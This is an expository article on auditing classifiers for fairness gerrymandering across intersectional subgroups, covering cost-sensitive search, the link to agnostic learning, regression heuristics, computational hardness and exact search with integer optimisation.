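| Employment | 378,817 | 11 | 18,381,599 |
| Public health coverage | 138,554 | 12 | 56,008,799 |

Checking everyone in the last dataset against every subgroup takes about 7.8 trillion steps. A computer doing a billion steps a second would need a little over two hours, which is tolerable for a single audit. But four more attributes with five values each would multiply the time by 6⁴ = 1,296, bringing it to nearly four months. Training a classifier against an auditor also requires an audit in every round, and often takes thousands of rounds.

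Subgroups defined by linear rules are much harder to list. There are infinitely many possible weights, although many of them pick out the same people. In one experiment, Kearns and colleagues audited 1,994 US communities using linear rules on 18 attributes. Such rules could split the communities into a subgroup and a remainder in more than 10⁴⁰ ways, so listing them all is impossible.

*humancompatible.detect* (2025), which describes a software toolkit for finding bias, raises the further difficulty that as the number of intersections grows exponentially, the number of people in each one shrinks exponentially. Kearns and colleagues are less worried, noting that a sample whose size grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, d, is enough to estimate averages for all 2ᵈ subgroups. The two positions are compatible. A size-weighted violation is an average over the whole sample, so it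 is no harder to estimate for a small subgroup than for a large one, but the false-positive rate within a small subgroup is much harder to estimate.

### Turning the search into a classification problem

To avoid listing the subgroups, Kearns and colleagues turn the search into cost-sensitive classification. In ordinary classification every mistake costs the same. In cost-sensitive classification, each person i has one cost for receiving label 0, written cᵢ⁰, and another for receiving label 1, written cᵢ¹. The task is to find the rule h in some class that minimises the total cost:

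Σ [h(Xᵢ) · cᵢ¹ + (1 − h(Xᵢ)) · cᵢ⁰].

A cost can be negative, which makes it a reward. Adding the same amount to both of a person's costs changes every rule's total equally, so the best rule stays the same. One can therefore always set the cost of label 0 to zero.

In an audit, label 1 means "in the subgroup", label 0 means "outside it", and the class of rules is G. The costs follow from the definition of the violation. Let n be the number of people in the data and pᵢ the chance that the randomised classifier D labels person i positive. To find subgroups with high FPRs:

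1. The weight α(g) is the number of negatives in the subgroup divided by n.
2. FPR(D, g) is the sum of pᵢ over the negatives in the subgroup, divided by the number of those negatives.
3. In the product α(g) · FPR(D, g), the number of negatives cancels. What remains is the sum of pᵢ over the negatives in the subgroup, divided by n.
4. Similarly, α(g) · FPR(D) is the overall FPR added up once for each negative in the subgroup, divided by n.
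5. Subtracting gives

α(g) · [FPR(D, g) − FPR(D)] = (1/n) Σ [pᵢ − FPR(D)], summing over the negatives in the subgroup.

Each negative therefore makes a fixed contribution to the violation, whoever else is in the subgroup. Positives contribute nothing. Since a cost-sensitive classifier minimises, the auditor changes the sign:

- For a positive, cᵢ⁰ = 0 and cᵢ¹ = 0.
- For a negative, cᵢ⁰ = 0 and cᵢ¹ = −(1/n) · [pᵢ − FPR(D)].

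Including an innocent person in the subgroup lowers the total cost if they are more likely than average to be flagged, and raises it if they are less likely. If any set of people could be a subgroup, the auditor would choose everyone who lowers the cost. The rules in G are coarser, so a subgroup usually includes some people who raise it.

The lowest total cost, with its sign changed, is the largest violation by a subgroup with a high FPR. A second run with all the signs reversed finds the largest violation by a subgroup with a low FPR. (Kearns and colleagues present the low-FPR search first, so their main formula has the opposite signs.) The auditor compares the larger of the two violations with γ.

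In the 800-person example, the classifier flags every Black man and the overall FPR is 50%, so each Black man whose true label is 0 has a cost of −(1/800) × (1 − 0.5) = −0.000625. The total cost for the 100 such men is −0.0625, which is the negative of the violation.

| Subgroup | Total cost, high-FPR search | Total cost, low-FPR search |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | −0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| White women | −0.0625 | 0.0625 |
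| Black women | 0.0625 | −0.0625 |
| White men | 0.0625 | −0.0625 |
| All men | 0 | 0 |
| Black men and white women | −0.125 | 0.125 |

An outside auditor who cannot see pᵢ can use the recorded decision, 0 or 1, in its place. The resulting costs are correct on average but noisier.

The cancellation in step 3 happens only because the constraint weights each gap by the subgroup's size. Without the weight, the gap would be an average over the subgroup, and the effect of adding one person would depend on who else was already in it, so there would be no fixed costs to give a classification algorithm. The weighting therefore has a computational justification as well as a statistical one, but this does not answer the objection that it leaves small minorities unprotected.

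Kearns and colleagues assume access to an "oracle", a procedure that always finds the rule in a class with the lowest weighted error. With an oracle for G, the audit takes two calls. Real algorithms fall short of this, and for most interesting classes nobody knows a fast algorithm that always succeeds.

### Auditing as prediction

A subgroup has a non-zero violation exactly when membership helps to predict the classifier's decisions among negatives, because members and non-members then have different chances of being flagged. An auditor can therefore treat the classifier's decisions as labels and try to learn them from the protected attributes, using only the rows for negatives.

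Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. Agnostic learning means finding a rule that predicts nearly as well as the best rule in a class, without assuming anything about how the labels arise. The weak version requires only a rule that beats a coin toss. If some rule in G has an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε, a weak agnostic learner must find one with an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε′, where ε′ may be smaller than ε. A rule's edge is the amount by which its accuracy exceeds one half.

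The proof starts with statistical parity and lets b be the overall share of people labelled positive. A subgroup becomes a prediction rule by guessing "positive" for members and "negative" for everyone else, or the reverse. Two lemmas connect the rule's accuracy to the subgroup's violation:

- If b is at most 1/2 and a subgroup has a violation of γ, one of its two guessing rules is right with probability at least b + γ.
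- If b is at least 1/2 and a guessing rule is right with probability at least b + γ, the subgroup or its complement has a violation of at least γ/2.

Both lemmas apply only when b is exactly 1/2, so the equivalence theorem is restricted to that case. It allows conversion between weak learners and auditing algorithms, with a loss of about a factor of two in each direction. A weak learner that finds an edge of γ − ε whenever an edge of γ exists gives a (γ, (γ − ε)/2)-auditing algorithm. Conversely, a (γ/2, γ/2 − ε)-auditing algorithm gives a learner that finds an edge of γ/2 − ε whenever an edge of γ exists.

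Kearns and colleagues handle false-positive parity by applying the theorem to negatives alone, with an overall FPR of 1/2. Their corollary keeps the theorem's numbers, but these need rescaling. Němeček and colleagues show that the size-weighted violation equals the statistical-parity violation among negatives multiplied by the share of the population that is negative. If half the population is negative, a violation of 0.02 among negatives is a violation of 0.01 by the usual, size-weighted definition.

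The factor of two turns out to come from the proof. Hsu and colleagues derive an exact relationship. Applied to negatives, with s as the subgroup's share of them and b as the overall FPR, it is

accuracy = bs + (1 − b)(1 − s) + 2v.

Here v is the violation among negatives, with a positive sign when the subgroup's FPR is above the overall rate. The first two terms give the accuracy the guess would have if membership and decisions were unrelated. When b is 1/2, they add up to 1/2 whatever the subgroup's size, so the edge is exactly 2v. The first lemma guarantees an edge of only v. An auditor can avoid losing this factor of two by setting the learner's target edge to 2γ.

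The 800-person example fits the formula. Suppose someone guesses that the classifier flags only Black men among the 400 negatives. The guess is right for everyone except white women, or 300 of the 400 people. The edge is 0.25, half of that is 0.125, and multiplying by the share of negatives, 0.5, gives 0.0625.

The restriction to an FPR of one half is more serious, because few useful classifiers have an FPR that high. Suppose the overall FPR is 10%, and a subgroup with a tenth of the negatives has an FPR of 30%. Among the negatives, guessing that the classifier flags all members of the subgroup and nobody else is right 86% of the time, while guessing that it flags nobody is right 90% of the time. An algorithm that searched only for the most accurate guess would choose the second and miss a subgroup with three times the overall FPR. Membership helps to predict the *chance* of being flagged,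 but it does not improve the best yes-or-no guess.

Hsu and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the subgroup's size. The first two terms of the formula are then constant, so the most accurate and least accurate guesses identify the subgroups with the largest violations in each direction. The auditor repeats the search for a series of sizes. Hsu and colleagues prove that, for linear rules and smoothly distributed data, dividing the range of sizes into equal steps reduces the violation found by at most twice the width of a step. For example, searching subgroup sizes from 10% to 90% of the population in 800 steps would reduce it by at most 0.002.

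Cost-sensitive classification needs no such correction, because its costs already subtract the overall FPR. Kearns and colleagues use it in their algorithms. They use weak agnostic learning for the theory, because existing proofs that learning is hard also apply to auditing. The equivalence between auditing and learning holds separately for each dataset, so a method such as logistic regression or boosting can audit a classifier well if it learns that classifier's decisions well on the data at hand, even if it might fail on artificial worst cases.

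### Searching with two linear regressions

In their experiments, Kearns and colleagues replace the oracle with linear regression, which is fast and widely available. Kearns and colleagues describe the procedure in their empirical study:

1. Fit one linear regression that predicts each person's cost for label 0, and another that predicts the cost for label 1.
2. Use the two regressions to predict both costs for any given person.
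3. Assign the label with the lower predicted cost.

When the auditor uses this procedure, the regressions take only the protected attributes as inputs. The cost of label 0 is always zero, so the first regression predicts zero for everyone. The subgroup consists of the people whose predicted cost for label 1 is negative, so it is defined by a linear rule. The researchers' public code, the Algowatch Project's *GerryFair*, uses such rules to audit both false-positive and false-negative rates.

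The procedure is a heuristic because the regression's objective can differ greatly from the auditor's. Regression minimises the squared error of the predicted costs, while the auditor wants the subgroup with the lowest total cost.

In the 800-person example, the costs add up to zero within each of four groups: men, women, Black people and white people. Neither race nor sex alone predicts a person's cost, so the best-fitting linear regression gives both a weight of zero. It predicts a cost of zero for everyone, so no one enters the subgroup and the audit finds no violation. Yet a linear rule can select Black men by giving one point for being Black and one for being male, then including everyone with more than one point. The heuristic therefore misses a violation of 0.0625 in a subgroup that belongs to the class it searches.

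The same thing happens whenever the protected attributes are yes-or-no and every marginal group has exactly the overall FPR. The costs are then uncorrelated with every attribute, so least-squares regression gives each attribute a weight of zero. The heuristic therefore cannot detect pure fairness gerrymandering, the problem that subgroup audits are meant to solve. With real data the marginal rates are rarely exactly equal, so the regression usually returns some subgroup, but which one may depend on small and perhaps accidental differences between marginal groups.

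In a less extreme case, the heuristic finds a violation but not the largest one. Suppose a randomised classifier has an FPR of 100% for Black men, 60% for white women, 40% for white men and 0% for Black women, with equal numbers of negatives in each cell. The average is 70% for men, 30% for women, and 50% for both Black and white people. Regression gives weight only to sex and returns "all men", whose violation is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Black men alone have a violation of 0.0625. With a tolerance of 0.01, the auditor correctly rejects the classifier, but its certificate misleadingly includes white men, who are less likely than average to be wrongly flagged. With a tolerance of 0.055, the auditor would wrongly answer "fair".

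One remedy is to use a more flexible model. AIF360, IBM's fairness toolkit, implements the same search and also accepts decision trees, support vector machines and kernel regression. A two-level decision tree can separate all four cells in the 800-person example and return Black men and white women as a single subgroup. A linear rule cannot define that subgroup, so changing the regression model also changes which subgroups the audit covers.

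Another heuristic, Bias Scan, searches one attribute at a time. As *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) explains, it finds the best set of values for one attribute while holding the others fixed, then moves on to the next until no change improves the score. The search can stop before reaching the highest-scoring group, so Bias Scan restarts it from several random points. Bias Scan was designed to find groups whose predicted risks are too high or too low, but the same procedure could use the size-weighted violation as its score. In the 800-person example, a search that started with the whole population would stop immediately, since restricting it to one sex or one race leaves the violation at zero. A search that started with all Black people would narrow to Black men or Black women at the next step.

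### What a "fair" answer is worth

Anyone with the data can check a certificate without knowing how the algorithm found it. They count the negatives in the subgroup, compute their FPR and confirm that the violation exceeds the tolerance. The certificate proves a violation in those data, but the sample may differ from the population it came from.

A heuristic search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists, because it may have missed one, as the regression missed Black men. In their empirical study, Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their auditor gives only a lower bound on unfairness, and that their trained classifiers could be less fair than they look. They checked one case by brute force, using just two protected attributes. The problem also occurs with real census data, where the exact solver used by Němeček and colleagues found linear subgroups with clearly larger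 violations than GerryFair did.

An auditor that runs the regression and then checks the resulting subgroup will never issue a false certificate for the data it has, so it meets the formal definition's requirement to answer "fair" when no violation exists. It isn't guaranteed to meet the other requirement, which is to issue a certificate whenever the violation is large. To support a "fair" verdict, an auditor needs a method that can rule out a violation in any subgroup in G, such as checking every subgroup or using a solver that proves its answer is the best possible.

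A missed violation matters more during training. The learner changes its classifier only in response to the subgroups that the auditor reports, so it does not respond to disparities that the search misses. If correcting the reported disparities creates one that the search misses, the reported violation will fall but the true one may not. A different search method would therefore give better evidence in the final check than the one used during training.

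### What the subgroup class leaves out

Even a perfect search covers only the subgroups in G, so it can miss a violation in any subgroup left out. Hsu and colleagues give the example of *DeGraffenreid v General Motors* (1976), a US case in which five Black women sued over a seniority system that had harmed Black women hired after 1970. The court in effect restricted G to marginal groups. It did not allow the women to sue specifically on behalf of Black women, as distinct from Black people or women, partly because the judge was concerned that protected classes would proliferate.

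Adding conjunctions to G would have covered Black women, but no conjunction of race and sex describes the worst-treated subgroup in the 800-person example, which is Black men and white women together. With a tolerance of 0.07, an auditor with a perfect search over conjunctions would therefore declare the classifier fair, although that subgroup's violation is 0.125.

Linear rules do no better here. Suppose a rule gives *b* points for being Black and *m* for being male, and includes everyone with more than *t* points. Including Black men and white women requires *b* + *m* > *t* and 0 > *t*, so *b* + *m* > 2*t*. Excluding Black women and white men requires *b* ≤ *t* and *m* ≤ *t*, so *b* + *m* ≤ 2*t*. These conditions contradict each other, so no linear rule can select exactly the Black men and white women.

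Leaving a subgroup out of G matters less when it consists of a few pieces that G does contain. Each person contributes separately to the violation, so the violation of several non-overlapping subgroups combined is the sum of their violations, with opposite signs for high and low FPRs. If k subgroups together have a violation of v, at least one of them must have a violation of v/k or more. Black men and white women together have a violation of 0.125, so at least one of the two must have a violation of 0.0625 or more, and in fact both do. With hundreds of pieces, v/k can be far below any reasonable tolerance.

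Certificates from the linear class can also be hard to read. On the census data about travel time, Němeček and colleagues compared the worst conjunction, "white women", with a linear rule found on the same data. The linear rule was a list of 18 weights and a threshold of −1.12, which makes it difficult to tell who is affected.

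## How hard the search is to compute

An auditor who cannot check every subgroup needs a faster method that never misses a large violation. Complexity theorists have good reasons to think that no such method exists for the usual subgroup classes. They call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For an audit, the size that matters most is d, the number of protected attributes. A method that takes d³ steps is fast in this sense, but checking every conjunction of d yes-or-no attributes is not, because it takes about 3ᵈ steps.

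### The worst case

Because auditing is equivalent to agnostic learning, Kearns and colleagues can draw on a long series of results about how hard learning is. They conclude that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are populations on which every polynomial-time auditor fails. This holds for false-positive parity with any of these subgroup classes:

- conjunctions of yes-or-no attributes, such as "Black and female"
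- halfspaces, the mathematical name for subgroups defined by linear rules
- polynomial thresholds of bounded degree, which also award points for products of attributes.

Multiplying attributes lets a rule pick out subgroups that no linear rule can. For example, if race is 1 for Black people and −1 for white people, and sex is 1 for men and −1 for women, the rule "race × sex > 0" selects Black men and white women.

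The theorem describes how running time grows with d for the worst possible population. An organisation has only one population and a fixed number of attributes, so a slow method may be fast enough. With ten yes-or-no attributes and 100,000 people, a computer doing a billion steps a second can check all 59,048 conjunctions in about six seconds. The theorem also shows only that some populations are hard, so ordinary ones may not be.

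Kearns and colleagues point out that people have trained useful classifiers with heuristics despite similar theorems. But this comparison makes auditing heuristics look more dependable than they are. Someone who trains a classifier can measure its accuracy on new data, and a classifier that falls somewhat short of the best possible is still useful. An auditor whose search finds nothing has no such measurement, because the output doesn't show whether the search missed a subgroup.

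In October 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption in complexity theory. It held that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes time exponential in its number of variables, n. Anthropic's algorithm, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), has a running time of 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n. That bound is still far from polynomial, so it does not affect theorems that assume only P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast algorithm). The refutation also does not make audits faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

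### What Gaussian data make possible

If the populations that are hardest to audit are artificial, auditing might be easier on a natural one. The most studied case is Gaussian data, where each attribute independently follows the standard bell curve. Fast algorithms already exist for agnostic learning of halfspaces on such data. Kearns and colleagues' equivalence holds for one distribution at a time, so an auditor might hope to use these algorithms directly.

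Hsu and colleagues explain that this fails because the equivalence requires a learner that can find rules only slightly better than a coin toss, while many of the Gaussian algorithms only guarantee an error rate within some multiple of the best. Suppose a classifier labels half the population positive, and a subgroup containing half the population has a violation of 0.02. Predictions of the classifier's decisions based on membership of that subgroup are wrong 46% of the time. A learner that guarantees an error rate of up to 1.1 times the best may return a rule that is wrong 50.6% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss.

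Boosting is the standard way to strengthen a weak learner. It trains the learner repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the people it misclassified. However, the reweighted data are not Gaussian, so the guarantee for Gaussian data no longer applies.

Hsu and colleagues search one subgroup size at a time, which also solves this problem. With the size fixed, the violation is an affine (straight-line) function of the error rate, so a learner whose error rate is within 2ε of the best finds a violation within ε of the largest. In the example, a learner within one percentage point of the best has an error rate of at most 47%, so it finds a subgroup with a violation of at least 0.015. The method needs no reweighting, but the learner's error rate must be within a fixed amount of the best rather than within a fixed multiple of it.

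A subgroup's size is easy to fix when the data are Gaussian. If the squares of a rule's weights add up to 1, the weighted sum follows the standard bell curve, so the threshold alone determines the size. A threshold of 1.28 gives a subgroup with 10% of the population, and a threshold of zero gives one with exactly half. A halfspace with a threshold of zero is called homogeneous.

For homogeneous halfspaces, Hsu and colleagues give a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which is a family of algorithms, one for each permitted error ε. With high probability, the algorithm for ε finds a homogeneous halfspace whose violation is within ε of the largest. The number of people it needs in the sample is roughly

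d^poly(1/ε),

where poly(1/ε) stands for some polynomial in 1/ε, and its running time is polynomial in that number.

This is a theoretical advance and not yet a usable audit. Even if the exponent were as small as 1/ε, an audit of 18 attributes with an error of 0.1 would need records on 18¹⁰ people, or about 3.6 trillion. An error of 0.1 is also very large, since the violation can never exceed 0.25. The scheme cannot search for a minority either, because homogeneous halfspaces always contain half the population.

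### What stays hard

For general halfspaces, with any threshold, Hsu and colleagues prove that auditing is hard even on Gaussian data. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extend the result to homogeneous halfspaces. If a problem called Learning With Errors is as hard as cryptographers believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee either of the following:

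- a violation within 1/log^(1/2+c) d of the largest, for any constant c > 0
- a violation that is at least an inverse-polynomial share of the largest, such as 1/d or 1/d¹⁰ of it.

Hsu and colleagues also show, for general halfspaces, that it is just as hard to determine whether a violation exists, without naming the subgroup.

Learning With Errors is a puzzle about noisy arithmetic:

1. Someone picks a number q and a secret list of d whole numbers.
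2. Each row of data contains a random list of d numbers between 0 and q − 1.
3. To label a row, they multiply its numbers by the matching secret numbers, add up the results, add a small random error and keep the remainder after dividing by q.
4. The solver receives many rows and has to say whether the labels came from step 3 or are simply random.

For example, with q = 11, a secret of (3, 5) and a row of (2, 4), the sum is 6 + 20 = 26. An error of 1 makes it 27, so the label is 27 modulo 11, which is 5. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would recover the secret from about d rows. But the errors grow as the solver combines equations, until the labels look random.

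The two papers assume that Learning With Errors is sub-exponentially hard, meaning that for every power α below 1, no algorithm running in time 2^(d^α) does noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm that took 2^(d/log d) steps would be faster than exponential without contradicting this assumption. The main evidence for the assumption comes from lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Oded Regev proved that solving Learning With Errors would give a quantum algorithm for estimating the length of the shortest vector in a lattice, and Huang and Juba note that the fastest known algorithm for that problem takes exponential time. The quantum attack that Anthropic published in November 2026 does not affect plain Learning With Errors, because it exploits algebraic structure that only some lattices have. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without that structure,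 according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

To connect the puzzle to auditing, both papers use a version in which the rows are Gaussian, the secret is a direction in space, and the remainder comes from dividing by a small number T. They turn each label into a classifier's decision, which is positive if the remainder is at most T/2 and negative otherwise. If the labels came from the secret, the people with positive decisions lie in thin parallel stripes perpendicular to the secret direction, separated by gaps of the same width. If the labels were random, positive decisions are equally likely everywhere, so every halfspace has a violation of zero. An auditor who could detect a violation in the striped population would therefore solve the puzzle.

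The remaining step is to prove that some halfspace in the striped population has a violation. Hsu and colleagues take two halfspaces that face each other and overlap in a narrow band inside one positive stripe. Together they cover everyone outside the band once and everyone inside it twice. Signed violations are sums of individual contributions, and the whole population's violation is zero, so the two halfspaces' signed violations add up to the band's. At least one halfspace therefore has at least half the band's violation. This argument does not work for homogeneous halfspaces, because two that face each other meet at zero and do not overlap.

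Huang and Juba instead examine the homogeneous halfspace that points in the secret direction. Its stripes alternate between positive and negative, starting with a positive one at zero. The bell curve falls with distance from zero, so each positive stripe contains slightly more people than the negative stripe just beyond it. The halfspace therefore has more than its share of positive decisions. Huang and Juba use Fourier analysis to prove that its violation is at least about T/40 when the random errors are small compared with the stripes.

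### How both Gaussian results can hold

The approximation scheme and the hardness theorem for homogeneous halfspaces are compatible because the scheme runs in polynomial time only when ε stays fixed as the number of attributes, d, grows. With ε = 0.05, for example, the exponent poly(1/ε) is a constant. To reach an error of 1/log^(1/2+c) d, ε must shrink as d grows, so the exponent grows as a power of log d and the running time is no longer polynomial.

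The guarantee of finding some share of the largest violation fails for a related reason. In the striped populations, T shrinks as d grows, and the largest violation that the proof guarantees eventually falls below any fixed ε. An algorithm that may miss the largest violation by ε can then return a subgroup with no violation.

Homogeneous and general halfspaces have had the same lower bound since the 2026 result, although the 2024 results suggested that homogeneous halfspaces were tractable and general ones hard. General halfspaces still lack a scheme comparable to the one for homogeneous halfspaces, but Huang and Juba could not prove that the general class is harder and leave the question open.

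Neither hardness result applies to an audit of any particular size. With 18 attributes (d = 18) and natural logarithms, 1/log^(1/2+c) d is about 0.6 when c is close to zero and 0.35 when c is 1/2. Both figures are above 0.25, the largest violation possible, so any subgroup an audit returned would be within that margin of the worst one. The bound starts to matter only when d is much larger.

### From positive decisions to false positives

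The Gaussian papers compare rates of positive decisions across the whole population. As with the equivalence theorem, an auditor can apply their results to false positives by keeping only the negatives and rescaling the violation.

After this conversion, the negatives must have a Gaussian distribution, which a Gaussian population does not guarantee. In the extreme case where everyone above average on some attribute is a positive, the negatives all come from the lower half of the bell curve, and the homogeneous halfspace of above-average people contains none of them. If true labels are unrelated to the protected attributes, the negatives do have the same distribution as the population, but then every subgroup has the same base rate. An auditor who expects base rates to differ has to check the distribution of the negatives directly, and centre and scale the attributes using only the negatives.

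Hsu and colleagues mention recent methods for testing whether data have the properties that Gaussian learning algorithms rely on. If the data passed the test and the audit found no large violation, the auditor could certify the classifier as fair, up to the algorithm's error. Real protected attributes would often fail the test. For example, the fourth power of a standard Gaussian attribute averages 3, while the fourth power of a yes-or-no attribute recorded as −1 or 1 is always 1.

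The hardness results carry over without this difficulty. If nobody in a population is a positive, the FPR is the rate of positive decisions, so the striped populations are already hard cases for a false-positive audit. Their FPR of one half is unusually high, but a lower rate does not help the auditor. If the classifier keeps only one in five of its positive decisions, chosen at random, the FPR falls to 10% and every violation shrinks by a factor of five, but this constant factor does not affect a theorem about growth with d.

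### Exact search with integer optimisation

An auditor with real data can give up the promise of polynomial time and use an exact solver, which may be slow but does not stop until it has the best answer. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, apply this approach to conjunctions. Given two sets of people, their measure is the largest difference between a subgroup's share of one set and its share of the other:

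maximum subgroup discrepancy = max |μ(S) − ν(S)|, over all subgroups S.

To audit false positives, let μ(S) be the subgroup's share of the negatives whom the classifier flags, and ν(S) its share of the negatives whom it does not flag. A little algebra then gives

size-weighted violation = Pr[y = 0] · FPR · (1 − FPR) · |μ(S) − ν(S)|,

where FPR is the overall rate. The first three factors are the same for every subgroup, so the subgroup with the largest discrepancy also has the largest violation. In the 800-person example, Black men are half of the flagged negatives and none of the others. Their discrepancy is 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, as before. With a randomised classifier, each negative counts partly as flagged and partly as unflagged, according to their chance of a positive label.

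Němeček and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. One variable for each possible condition, such as "female", is 1 if the rule includes that condition and 0 if not. Another for each person is 1 if they belong to the subgroup. The constraints keep the two consistent:

- A person who fails any included condition is outside the subgroup.
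- A person who meets every included condition is inside it.
- The subgroup must contain a minimum number of people, which was ten in their experiments.

A solver typically begins by allowing the variables to take fractional values, which gives a quick upper limit on the discrepancy. It then splits the problem into branches by fixing variables at 0 or 1, and discards any branch whose upper limit is no higher than the largest discrepancy found so far. When no branches remain, the subgroup with the largest discrepancy found is the worst-treated one in the data.

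The experiments used ten datasets from the US Census Bureau, with between 13,837 and 378,817 people. The five largest searches each compared the populations of two states on 14 attributes and covered 5,772,124,799 subgroups. Checking all of these subgroups for the 192,278 people in the comparison of California and Wyoming would take nearly 13 days at a billion steps a second. Němeček and colleagues gave the commercial solver Gurobi ten minutes per run. They did 250 runs, using five sample sizes and five random seeds for each dataset. Gurobi failed to finish 13 of them, all on three datasets with many people and many attributes. It always found a discrepancy at least as large as those found by two rule-learning heuristics, Ripper and BRCG, whose answers sometimes varied between runs on identical data.

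These runs compared residents of different states, or people with different outcomes, such as incomes above and below $50,000. None audited a classifier. Some of the differences were very large, with a discrepancy of about 0.7 for the worst subgroup in the comparison of Hawaii and Maine. A large discrepancy helps the solver discard branches early, so a nearly fair classifier could take longer to audit. But an auditor doesn't need the exact maximum. If 70% of people are negatives, the overall FPR is 10% and the tolerance is 0.01, the solver can stop once it has proved that no discrepancy exceeds 0.01/(0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.16.

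The toolkit *humancompatible.detect* implements the method with the open-source solver HiGHS and reports the subgroup it finds as a readable conjunction. Its demonstration uses invented data in which every race and every age band has the same rate of positive outcomes. The toolkit correctly identifies the disadvantaged subgroup, "Blue" people aged 18 or under, with a discrepancy of 0.11. A linear regression on race and age would miss this disparity because the marginal rates are equal. The toolkit can save time by sampling a large dataset at random, but it then proves the answer is the best possible only for the people in the sample.

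### When a solver finds no violation

Hsu and colleagues warn against treating a solver's failure to find a violation as proof that the classifier is fair. Solvers are fast partly because they use rounded arithmetic and complicated rules for discarding branches, but rounding errors or mistakes in those rules can produce wrong answers. They write that building a fast solver that is guaranteed to be right when it finds no solution is still a research problem.

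The auditor can check any subgroup that the solver returns, but a "fair" verdict relies on the solver discarding only branches that could safely be ruled out. Rounding errors of a few millionths hardly matter when the tolerance is 0.01, but a branch discarded by mistake could contain the worst subgroup.

For conjunctions, the auditor can often check every subgroup instead of relying on the solver. Even the 13-day check for California and Wyoming would take just over an hour if divided among 256 processors. An agency with a dozen or so protected attributes can therefore use a solver during development and check every conjunction before it declares the classifier fair. There are too many linear rules on 18 attributes to check each one, so a "fair" verdict for that class depends on the solver being correct.

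## The audit as a maximisation over multipliers

An audit checks an existing classifier. Training one under the same fairness constraint requires a way to compare a classifier that makes more errors with one that violates the constraint by more. Lagrange multipliers allow this comparison by setting a penalty per unit of violation. Finding the multipliers that maximise a given classifier's penalty is the same problem as finding the subgroup with the largest violation.

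### A price per unit of violation

The earlier example of mixing an accurate classifier with a constant one shows how a multiplier works. The accurate classifier has an error rate of 15% and a violation of 0.02 in a single subgroup, and the constant one has an error rate of 30% and no violation. If the learner has only these two, the most accurate choice that meets a tolerance of 0.01 is the half-and-half mixture, which has an error rate of 22.5%.

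Now drop the constraint and charge the learner a price λ for each unit of violation above the tolerance. A classifier's total cost is

error + λ · (violation − γ).

| Price λ | Cost of the accurate classifier | Cost of the constant classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.150 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 7.5 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.200 |

The constant classifier's penalised error falls as the multiplier rises because it leaves some of the tolerance unused, which makes its penalty term negative. When the multiplier is below 7.5, the accurate classifier has the lowest penalised error, but it violates the constraint. Above 7.5, the constant classifier has the lowest, but it gives up more accuracy than the constraint requires. At exactly 7.5, both classifiers and every mixture of them have a penalised error of 0.225, which is also the lowest error rate the constraint allows. The half-and-half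 mixture solves the original problem.

### The learner's problem and its Lagrangian

Kearns and colleagues write the learner's full problem as follows:

minimise err(D)

subject to Φ₊(D, g) ≤ 0 and Φ₋(D, g) ≤ 0 for every g in G.

Here err(D) is the randomised classifier's average error rate. As before, Φ₋ is positive when a subgroup's false-positive rate is too far above the overall rate, and Φ₊ is positive when it is too far below. Each of these constraints gets its own multiplier, which cannot be negative. Adding the priced violations to the error gives the Lagrangian:

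L(D, λ) = err(D) + Σ [λ₊(g) · Φ₊(D, g) + λ₋(g) · Φ₋(D, g)], summing over the subgroups g in G.

At most one of a subgroup's two multipliers needs to be nonzero. Φ₊ and Φ₋ add up to −2γ, so lowering both multipliers by δ raises the objective by 2γδ. A player choosing multipliers to maximise the objective will therefore lower both until one reaches zero. Only the difference between the two affects the learner's choice of classifier, so Agarwal and colleagues replace each pair with a single multiplier that can be positive or negative.

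### From infinitely many subgroups to finitely many

A class of linear rules defines infinitely many subgroups, but in a finite dataset many of them contain the same people. Kearns and colleagues count each distinct set of people once, so they need only finitely many multipliers. For example, suppose the only protected attribute is age and the rules have the form "older than t". There are infinitely many thresholds, but among 100 people of different ages they produce only 101 subgroups, counting the empty one.

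Any n people have 2ⁿ subsets, so the number of distinct subgroups is always finite. Sauer's lemma gives a much lower limit, which depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of people that its rules can divide in every possible way. The class of rules "older than t" has a VC dimension of 1, because some t will include or exclude any one person, but no t selects the younger of two people without the older. For a class with VC dimension d, the lemma says that n people contain at most as many subgroups as there are subsets with d or fewer members, which grows roughly as nᵈ.

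Linear rules on 18 attributes have a VC dimension of 19. By the lemma, they can define fewer than 10⁴⁶ subgroups of the 1,994 US communities in the data, out of about 10⁶⁰⁰ possible subsets.

No computer could store that many multipliers, so the benefit is theoretical. The same counting applies to the learner's classifiers, because they matter only through the labels they give to the people in the data. The learner's problem is then to minimise a linear function subject to finitely many linear inequalities. This is a linear programme, so the standard theorems apply.

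### Classifier first or prices first

The constrained problem is equivalent to

min over D of max over λ ≥ 0 of L(D, λ).

In this version the learner chooses D first, and the multipliers then take the values that maximise its loss. If D meets every constraint, no Φ is positive, so the loss is highest when every multiplier is zero, and it equals err(D). If D breaks a constraint, raising that constraint's multiplier increases the loss without bound. The learner therefore does best with the most accurate D that meets every constraint, whose error rate Kearns and colleagues call OPT.

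Reversing the order gives

max over λ ≥ 0 of min over D of L(D, λ).

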